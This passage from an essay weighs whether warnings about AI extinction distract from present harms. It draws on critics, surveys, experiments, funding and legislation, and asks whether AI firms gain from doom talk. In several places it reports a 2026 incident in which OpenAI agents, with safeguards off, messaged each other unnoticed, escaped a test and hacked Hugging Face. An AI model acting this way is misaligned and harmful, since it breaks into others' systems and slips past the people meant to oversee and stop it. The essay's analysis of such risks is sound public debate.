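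Coxon offered no new evidence. Forlini complains that he named no project to stop, no decision that had gone wrong and no law that would help, and she quotes another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, as saying that Coxon wasn't revealing any non-public information. This is a fair criticism of the post as whistleblowing. But his main claim was about what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger and Marks provided some evidence for that claim by confirming that it was true of them.

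The science writer Philip Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but have a weak case. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) recalls that when CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the recent hacking. Ball says he could have made up that story himself without inside knowledge, and that Hubinger's 10% estimate seems to have no basis. His complaint about the estimate is reasonable, though a confident estimate of zero would also need a derivation.

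Ball also objects to newspapers saying the model had "gone rogue", a phrase that plays down OpenAI's role. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards, had left a route to the internet and could have switched the agents off at any time if it had been paying attention. She is right that OpenAI was responsible. Her point is less reassuring about control, because OpenAI wasn't paying attention even though it is one of the best-resourced AI developers in the world.

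Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough, and that many key innovations are missing. AI companies answer that AI will make those innovations itself, which he regards as a way to avoid the technical details. He wrote this before an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem that autumn, and he gives no test that would show he was wrong. AI is also doing a growing share of AI research, which makes the companies' answer harder to dismiss, even if it may never lead to an intelligence explosion.

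Newport is more persuasive about the Hugging Face attack, which he calls negligent. He compares it to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He thinks OpenAI took the risk because it believes humanity's fate depends on who builds superintelligence first, and he expects the near future to bring "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Osborne, who says that fear of superintelligence hides present harms, could add Newport's argument that the pursuit of superintelligence is causing some of them.

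Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, concedes the most to the other side. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts that Coxon is well placed to report what people at the two companies think. Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, and he thinks superintelligence has not arrived yet but presumably will eventually. His main objection is that even a superintelligent system with a motive would need some way to annihilate a whole species, and he has never seen anyone on the other side explain this with any sophistication. He found that explanation the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares' 2025 book, and he thinks that people who predict a war between humans and machines know very little about war.

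The usual reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting the moves. But a beginner with enough extra pieces will win, and humanity would start with a very large advantage in people, land and weapons. Marcus therefore has a strong case against extinction by 2030. His case is weaker against a gradual and permanent loss of control, which would not require a war, and it gives little reassurance about later decades if he is right that superintelligence is coming.

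### Whose expertise counts

Osborne can't tell from physics whether an AI agent will obey its instructions, or how a government would react if it didn't. His experience with coding agents is probably more relevant than his work in quantum theory. Physicists also disagree about AI risk. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that people treated Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI as if they came from a guru. Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said on the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Anyone who trusts Osborne because he is a physicist has to explain why Hawking doesn't deserve the same trust.

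People in the industry do know things that outsiders don't. The model behind most of the July attack was never public, and some of OpenAI's staff had seen the agents exchanging messages nearly two months before anyone outside heard about it. Someone who trains these systems can also judge how fast they are improving. But this doesn't make them an authority on epidemics, warfare or the resilience of governments, where the argument has its largest gaps.

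Ball goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable, because most of its predictions have been wrong and its leaders have come to believe their own myths. His argument has some merit, because Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, and those who resign in public are likely to be the most worried. Marks's remark about senior staff could mean that people worry more as they learn more, or just that the earliest recruits were the most worried to begin with. Owning shares could bias employees in either direction, since they gain if the public thinks AI is powerful and lose if regulators decide it is too dangerous to sell. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, so he at least could not profit from them by making AI seem powerful.

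Ball also calls Coxon and Hubinger "mere foot soldiers". That is unfair to Hubinger, who, according to Gilman (2026) in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, leads alignment science at Anthropic. Even if the label were accurate, the argument would be weak, because junior staff often see more of the daily work than their managers do.

The most useful witnesses are people who have access to the systems but don't work for the company, and they can be alarmed too. Cotra, one of the three who investigated the July attack, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot "and might be the last one we get". This was her personal opinion. She is independent of OpenAI but not of the outlook that Ball criticises, because she belongs to a research community that was worried about AI long before 2026. AISI is further removed from both OpenAI and that outlook, but it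 can test a model before release only if the developer cooperates. MacInnes reports that Anthropic refused to submit Mythos 5.1.

### Severe harm short of extinction

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, told Gilman that people expect AI either to bring heaven on earth or to kill everyone, with "nothing in between, which seems kind of silly to me". Osborne's contrast between doom and present harms has a similar gap. An AI-driven cyberattack that shut down hospitals or a power grid could kill people without being an existential catastrophe, and it would not yet count as a present harm.

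Marcus takes this possibility seriously. A month after he dismissed extinction by 2030, he warned that AI would cost lives and that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Governments take it seriously too. The NCSC sees a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences don't keep up. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase normally means a probability of about 40 to 50%. In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that AI would transform cyber risk within months rather than years.

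These are forecasts, but they are much easier to check than a forecast of extinction, because large cyberattacks have happened before. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which had nothing to do with AI, led the English health service to cancel about 19,000 appointments. Analysts can combine records like that with results such as Zero Energy's to estimate how likely an attack is and what it would cost, much as insurers do for floods. The estimates will be rough, but analysts can make them before the harm happens.

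The Hugging Face incident fits both sides of Osborne's division. It was a present harm by any ordinary definition, because an identifiable company suffered a break-in. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an automated monitor that doesn't represent the organisation's official views, treats it as actual damage and not just a near miss. The incident is also the best evidence so far for the loss of control that Osborne regards as a fantasy. Requiring companies to monitor their internal tests would have helped against both the harm that occurred and anything worse the same failure might cause.

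Osborne could add large cyberattacks to his list of present harms with little change to his argument. They have victims who can sue, and often a company that failed to take obvious precautions, so they suit his legal remedy. But he would have to stop treating talk of the future as fantasy, and accept that some of the people he accuses of spreading apocalyptic stories were right to worry about what AI agents would do unsupervised.

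## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Osborne called debates about superintelligence and the singularity a dangerous distraction, according to Business Insider. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who study the social effects of technology, made a similar complaint in the journal Nature in 2016, writing that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

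The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms became common in 2023. In May, about a week before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Fortune (2023) quoted Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had led research on AI ethics at Google. She said that treating a language model as if it could think for itself shifts responsibility from its builders to the tool, and "takes the attention away from real harms". A month later, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race one another, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

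Osborne revived the complaint when public discussion of existential risk seemed to be fading. Two months after his essay, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) remarked that people had moved on from the subject and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Both the subject and the complaint came back in September 2026 with Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Marcus wrote that a constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies had made the situation worse. Gebru took a view very close to Osborne's in an October interview, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said that claims of existential risk were overblown and that technology leaders wanted to avoid liability under existing laws.

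Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, holds a milder version of Osborne's view. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, he told Mills (2026) that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that he had a thousand other worries about things already on their way. His main example was jobs, and he wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them.

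"Distraction" covers at least three claims. Talk of extinction might make people worry less about present harms, move money and researchers away from them, or take up the time of lawmakers and regulators. Evidence for one of these effects is of little use in judging the others, because a government can neglect a problem that worries most of its voters.

Present harms can get a smaller share of attention without getting less attention. Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI, 90 of them on present harms. A scare about extinction then doubles the total to 200 hours, of which 120 go to present harms. Their share has fallen from 90% to 60%, but they get a third more time. Critics often point to a falling share, but to support their argument they would need to show that the hours fell.

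### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction claim from newspaper articles and blog posts. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
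- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.

A further premise is that if these effects occur, talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with the harm AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and pictures, did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

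They accept that executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but note that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement too, and that tobacco and energy companies usually gained their great influence over policy by playing risks down. They think lobbying for self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but companies in most industries do it and don't need to invoke extinction.

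They find little evidence that companies frame discussion around the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks, which would be strange if the company wanted everyone to discuss the dangers of its work. They concede that a company could distract people somewhat by talking only about systems that don't exist yet and playing down current harms. That would be risky, since frightened politicians may regulate sooner.

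The claim about political leaders fits the evidence least well. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive.

Swoboda and colleagues reply to the linking premise that attention isn't always zero-sum. They allow for some trade-offs, since work such as removing biased material from training data might do nothing about existential risk. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported".

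Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in its development. That is a reason to read the paper carefully, but it doesn't affect the logic, which anyone can check. A more serious weakness is that the paper mostly shows that critics haven't proved their case, not that no distraction occurs. The reconstruction also includes claims that Osborne's argument doesn't need. He could be wrong about investment and executives and still be right if talk of extinction takes attention from present harms in some other way.

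### What headlines do to people's worries

The best test of the claim about public concern is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

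The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: existential risks, present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, and the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

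The three studies measured 19 outcomes, including support for regulating AI, willingness to sign a petition for responsible development, and belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI. They tested the distraction claim on three of these outcomes: how capable AI is of causing a harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how serious it would be.

The researchers registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. If the headlines had no effect on anything, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the researchers also report p-values adjusted for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the one observed. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines in points on each scale, with adjusted p-values in brackets.

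| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
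| Seriousness of present harms, 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

As expected, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven effects on how people rated present harms were positive, though only one of those was clearly more than chance. If the headlines had distracted people, these effects should have been negative. In every group, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely.

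The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold after adjustment. People who had read about extinction seemed to think that bias or job losses would matter less if they happened. Critics such as Osborne would predict this, and the paper's title does not mention it. But the third study, which was larger, did not reproduce the drop. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a real effect as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

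The experiments' limits matter more than this one result. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas the critics are complaining about years of coverage. By 2024, participants had also lived through the 2023 wave of extinction stories. If those stories had already lowered concern about present harms, they would have lowered it in the group that read nothing too, and the comparison would not show the effect.

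The questions also didn't make anyone choose between risks. A person can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a committee has limited time, and the hours it gives to superintelligence are unavailable for data labellers. People may be able to worry about both even when a legislature lacks time for both, so the experiments can't show what a legislature would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise says that the result counts against the claim that individuals are distracted but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself says only, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

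Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, said when the study came out that he had been wrong to think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He had given up the idea more than a year earlier, after watching campaigners on existential risk and on present harms benefit from each other's work in Washington even though the two groups mostly refused to cooperate.

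### Which warnings move the public

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of survey, which made people choose between messages about AI. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random from a set of 18, and the person chose the most and the least compelling, so everyone saw each message about three times. The set had three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

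Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well, with the least variation between messages. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and it came fourth out of six even among 18- to 24-year-olds, the age group that liked it most.

Two of the paper's authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI, and the paper treats existential risk as real, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But the method gives only relative scores, so a theme can come last and still persuade people. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a politician. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

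If extinction is the least compelling thing anyone can say about AI, it seems unlikely to push worries about jobs and children out of people's minds. Search data fit this. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letters of 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

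Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, had looked at similar data in 2023. He compared how much attention present harms received before and after the spring of that year, using five kinds of evidence: web searches, the social media followings of well-known critics, charitable grants, government policy, and the history of environmentalism. He thought each kind was weak by itself.

Searches for AI ethics organisations and their leading figures held steady or rose after the extinction stories. Grunewald then tried to separate the effect of those stories from the general rise in interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 of a standard deviation. Searches for copyright fell by the same amount. For most topics he found no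 clear effect. The fall in copyright searches is relevant to Osborne's argument because he lists copyright among the harms, but people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

The critics' Twitter followings grew at least as fast during the scare as before it, and at least three critics, including Narayanan, had a sudden jump in followers. Dismissing the risk of extinction seems to be a good way to get attention when that risk is widely discussed.

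### Money and researchers

Large sums have gone to work on existential risk. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, cite $336 million that the American foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions a gift of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute. It dates the gift to 2024, when journalists reported it, but the institute received it in 2021 as cryptocurrency, so the panic of 2023 did not attract the money.

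A large budget for one cause isn't evidence that another cause lost money. Open Philanthropy's other big programmes covered areas such as global health and farm animal welfare. If it had not been concerned about superintelligence, it would probably have bought more malaria nets, and there is little reason to think it would have paid for psychiatric care for labellers in Nairobi.

Grunewald found no sign that charities working on present harms were struggling either. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants in 2023 to several of them, including the research institute Gebru founded. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for such work but gave no timetable. This evidence covers only the first few months after the scare, and foundations can take longer than that to change their priorities.

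Critics have a better case about public money, because a government, unlike a foundation devoted to existential risk, can choose to spend more on present harms. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, whose early work concentrated on the most advanced models. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help existing regulators cope with AI. Those regulators handle discrimination, privacy and unsafe products, the kinds of problem Osborne wants governments to address.

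There is very little evidence on whether talk of extinction draws researchers away from present harms. Loi and colleagues suggest that, within alignment, work on existential risk crowds out work on more immediate problems, such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions. This is plausible because both kinds of work would need the same specialists, but they don't count how many people have moved from one to the other.

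### Lawmakers since 2023

Osborne's argument depends most on the claim about lawmakers, since he wants the state to act. The record for 2023 is mixed. In October of that year President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The British summit at Bletchley Park the following month gave more attention to existential risk. Grunewald counted four roundtables on risks there, three of them on related subjects. He considered this weak evidence that existential risk was crowding out present harms, because an international summit is a natural place to discuss dangers that cross borders.

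American states were meanwhile passing far more AI laws. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, cite a rise in AI-related state laws from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. In a separate count, the National Conference of State Legislatures listed about 100 measures in 38 states in 2025. These counts don't measure the quality of the laws, and some laws only set up a committee to study the subject.

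Migineishvili and colleagues read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one and compared them with the academic literature on AI risks. None of the reports gave attention to AI systems that pursue goals of their own, a risk that appears in 48% of that literature. If talk of extinction had held these politicians' attention, it should have appeared in their reports. Yet the reports still treated present harms briefly and vaguely, because they gave more space to AI's benefits. In these states, hope of economic growth took more attention away from present harms than fear of extinction did.

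In Washington, federal protection against present harms also shrank in 2025, under a government that had little patience with talk of extinction. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January and described such rules as barriers to innovation. Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris the next month that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. In December the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, cancelled an order it had made a year earlier against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The commission said the order burdened AI innovation too much.

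Attention to present harms didn't shrink everywhere. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. That autumn California passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and within weeks the same legislators' separate law on companion chatbots, meant partly to protect teenagers, was also passed.

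It is too early to judge the effect of the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation, because most state legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions by then. The courts carried on with copyright cases as usual, since judges decide the cases people bring regardless of what is in the news.

### The case for limited time

The best argument for Osborne's side begins with the fact that a legislature can pass only a few major laws in a session. Each needs hearings, expert staff and a senior politician willing to call in favours for it. A minister who has promised one AI bill will have to leave some issues out of it. The British government elected in July 2024 promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but made no similar promise about data labellers or machine-written text.

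Britain also has a public body that explicitly dropped a present harm. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. This is real displacement, and Osborne's critics should admit it. But the same announcement created a team to study criminal uses of AI, including the production of child abuse images, so the institute replaced bias with another present harm as well as future ones. Parliament also kept arguing about Osborne's subjects. In spring 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly held up a data bill because it wanted AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had used.

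AlgorithmWatch's position paper has a more theoretical argument. Loi and colleagues agree that work on near and distant risks could in principle be complementary. They think this breaks down under longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Longtermists often compare options by expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future, and that some policy lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million:

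1,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000,000 expected lives

By this reckoning, the policy is better than one that would certainly save 100,000 people alive today. Almost any present harm would count for less in such a comparison, which leaves out rights and dignity. The probabilities are personal judgments, but the arithmetic makes them look like measurements. Loi and colleagues argue that the people who advise governments will inevitably put present harms second if they think this way.

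This is a good objection to longtermism, but many people who fear AI don't rely on that view. Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, which means more than 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. Anyone who accepts that estimate can give the risk priority without a theory about future generations, so the dispute with those who reject it is about the facts rather than how to weigh lives.

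The paper also traces a route by which such ideas reached the US Senate. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators in charge of a series of forums on AI policy. Of the nine forums held in autumn 2023, one was about doomsday scenarios and others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and liability, and copyright, so the organisers don't seem to have cared only about extinction. The forums led to no comprehensive law on any of these subjects, so it would be hard to say that the doomsday session took anything from the others.

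Nature also argues that talk of an all-powerful technology could feed a race between countries. A government might be persuaded that it must get there first, and then decide that consumer protection would slow it down too much. In that case, fear of extinction would damage present regulation even if it drew no attention away from present harms. This fits some of what happened in Washington in 2025, but so does ordinary commercial rivalry with China, and nobody has found a way to measure the two separately.

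### How worries reinforce each other

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes how alarm about extinction could either reduce or increase attention to present harms. If the total attention available for AI is fixed, more attention to existential risk leaves less for present harms. But if the alarm makes people take the whole subject more seriously, the total grows, and present harms can receive more attention too. He cites a 2023 experiment in which people who had first read about existential risk gave more support to work on present harms. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, says he sympathizes with the safety side, and he does not call any of the evidence conclusive.

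Later political events give this some support. The executive order that Trump revoked covered both kinds of risk, so its protections against both ended on the same day. The remedies also overlap. A duty to report serious incidents or to let outsiders inspect a system helps with both biased hiring programs and agents that escape from a test. Brauner and Chan (2023) had already argued in their TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that concern about doomsday was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

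Environmentalism was the last of Grunewald's five strands and the one he trusted least as a reply to critics. People often say that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing or the loss of birds. He suspected this was partly because few environmentalists care only about such immediate problems, and that those few do grumble about the focus on climate change. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and gets much less attention than the climate. But rich countries had cleaned up much of their air before they took up climate change, so concern about the climate did not prevent that cleanup.

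### Whether the danger is real

Grunewald came to think that the dispute about distraction was not important. People who call existential risk a distraction nearly always think it is tiny or unknowable, and people who defend discussing it think it is large. If they agreed about its size, he argued, they would have little left to disagree about. Häggström also thinks the dispute depends largely on whether the danger is real.

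The philosopher Huw Price thinks the burden of proof is heavier for those who dismiss the risk of extinction. He and Connelly first answered Nature's editorial in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and Price then developed the argument in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The second title refers to his rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the species. Anyone who dismisses the danger would have to show that it is below that limit, and Price doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to do so.

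The comparison with aviation is loose, because it isn't clear what in AI would correspond to one flight. Almost any frightening story could also meet such a low threshold. Price answers that the leading scientists who give these warnings put the probability far above one in ten million. His rule is still a fair challenge to Osborne's unqualified statement that the apocalypse isn't coming, since neither physics nor the events of 2026 justifies that much confidence.

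But the rule only covers when a government should take a danger seriously, while Osborne's complaint is about how much time the government should spend on it. That depends on both the size of the risk and what another hour of work would achieve. A committee that has held twenty hearings on superintelligence and none on data labelling should probably hold the next one on labelling, even if it believes superintelligence is by far the greater threat. Grunewald's conclusion is a little too simple, because two people could agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about that hearing.

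Osborne's own remedy eases the competition for lawmakers' time. He wants judges and regulators to apply existing laws, which takes up their time but requires much less time from legislatures.

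## Whether AI companies gain from warnings of catastrophe

Osborne told Business Insider that AI firms present themselves as guardians against catastrophe and end up "treated like national-security actors rather than product vendors". He thinks this reduces their liability, discourages ordinary regulation and brings them deference, secrecy and public subsidies.

Osborne argues that when AI companies warn of catastrophe, governments respond by making them part of national security. Regulators then go easier on the companies, he says, and people harmed by their products find it harder to get compensation. Companies certainly do issue such warnings, and governments do treat some of them as strategic assets, but it is much less clear that the warnings are the reason for this treatment.

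### The tobacco comparison

Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* begins in December 1953, when American tobacco executives met in New York, worried that the government would act on research into the harm smoking does. They decided to call for more research instead of fighting the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril says that AI executives do something new by drawing attention to harm that hasn't happened yet, which makes current problems look small and suggests that only AI's makers can control it.

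In this account, both the cigarette companies' doubts about the evidence and the AI companies' warnings of catastrophe are meant to delay regulation. But doubt about the evidence gave the government a reason to wait, while a warning that a product might kill everyone gives it a reason to act. The warning therefore helps an AI company only if the government's response leaves out the rules the company wants to delay.

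Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen's speech of September 2023, in which she repeated the extinction warning and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. He adds that a few months later she pushed to water down much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. But the Commission's big proposal to delay and loosen the act came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and the Commission gave simplicity and competitiveness as its reasons. In the meantime, the warnings probably led the EU to add rules. It adopted the act with duties for the most powerful models that were not in the original 2021 draft. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that the EU also put Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, in charge of a working group on the code of practice for those models.

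Osborne also accuses executives of duplicity because they signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a moratorium on new language models and none of them stopped. The accusation is fair in the case of Elon Musk, who was setting up xAI at the time. But Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind didn't sign the letter. Two months later they signed the statement on extinction, which didn't ask anyone to stop.

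Nuclear power may be a better comparison than tobacco. Kayser-Bril points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. It had good reason to, because fear of accidents made it one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world. But the same fear also led to limits on its liability. Insurers would not cover the worst case, so in 1957 the US Congress capped what nuclear operators would have to pay after an accident. Osborne could take this as proof that an industry can turn a possible catastrophe into protection from lawsuits, but it is poor evidence that fear of catastrophe makes governments stop regulating.

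### What other critics say about motives

The published argument closest to Osborne's is by James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork. He wrote in Noema that AI companies have cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires enormous amounts of capital and very little regulation. He thinks talk of an arms race with China then makes national security a reason to override democratic debate.

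Not all of Osborne's examples support the claim that AI companies gain from warnings of catastrophe. He objects that President Biden's 2023 order on AI put its strictest obligations on the largest models. But those obligations burdened the companies he says benefit from being seen as guardians, because they had to give the government technical information and show that their models met safety limits. He also describes how OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back after staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, its main funder, offered to hire them. O'Sullivan concludes that people set superintelligence rhetoric aside when it conflicts with the interests of capital. If so, OpenAI's power comes more from Microsoft's money than from the rhetoric.

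In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport responds to a report that Anthropic published in June 2026 about AI that improves itself. He calls AI companies' warnings of catastrophe "doom trolling". He imagines Ford publishing a slick report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they must stop work and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

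Newport's choice leaves out the possibility that someone can believe the warnings and still have a reason to continue building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that a careful company can reduce it by pulling its rivals towards better practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Ford's case is different because a dangerous truck is off the road once Ford stops selling it, whereas if Anthropic stopped, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would continue. Amodei may be wrong about his influence on those companies, and his argument is very convenient for him to believe.

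Newport agrees with Osborne about the remedy. In his New York Times article, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, he argues that companies should discuss AI as they would any other consumer product and take full responsibility for any harm it causes.

People can ask more of AI companies without deciding whether the companies' warnings are sincere. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, an article for Oxford University, argue that the public funds and fuels a technology whose makers warn of existential risk, and should demand more than promises of economic growth. Walther (2026), in *Tech Companies Can’t Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone*, considers the threat to humanity too serious to rely on a handful of companies to prevent it.

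### Where security status comes from

AI companies now do a lot of security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These were useful to the companies, but much smaller than the army's agreement with Palantir the following month, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, tells customers it will help America defeat its enemies, and its sales don't depend on fear of superintelligence. In December 2022, months before the statement on extinction, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

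Anthropic, the company that warns most about catastrophe, has fared worst with the US government. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government was treating Anthropic as a national-security actor, but with little of the deference Osborne describes.

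The events of September 2026 fit Osborne's account better. AI agents had been breaking into outside systems, and Coxon's resignation had made extinction a question for lawmakers and investors, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The White House responded with a one-page agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. President Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A president would be unlikely to respond to a run of exploding cars with a voluntary agreement and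 praise for the carmakers' self-policing.

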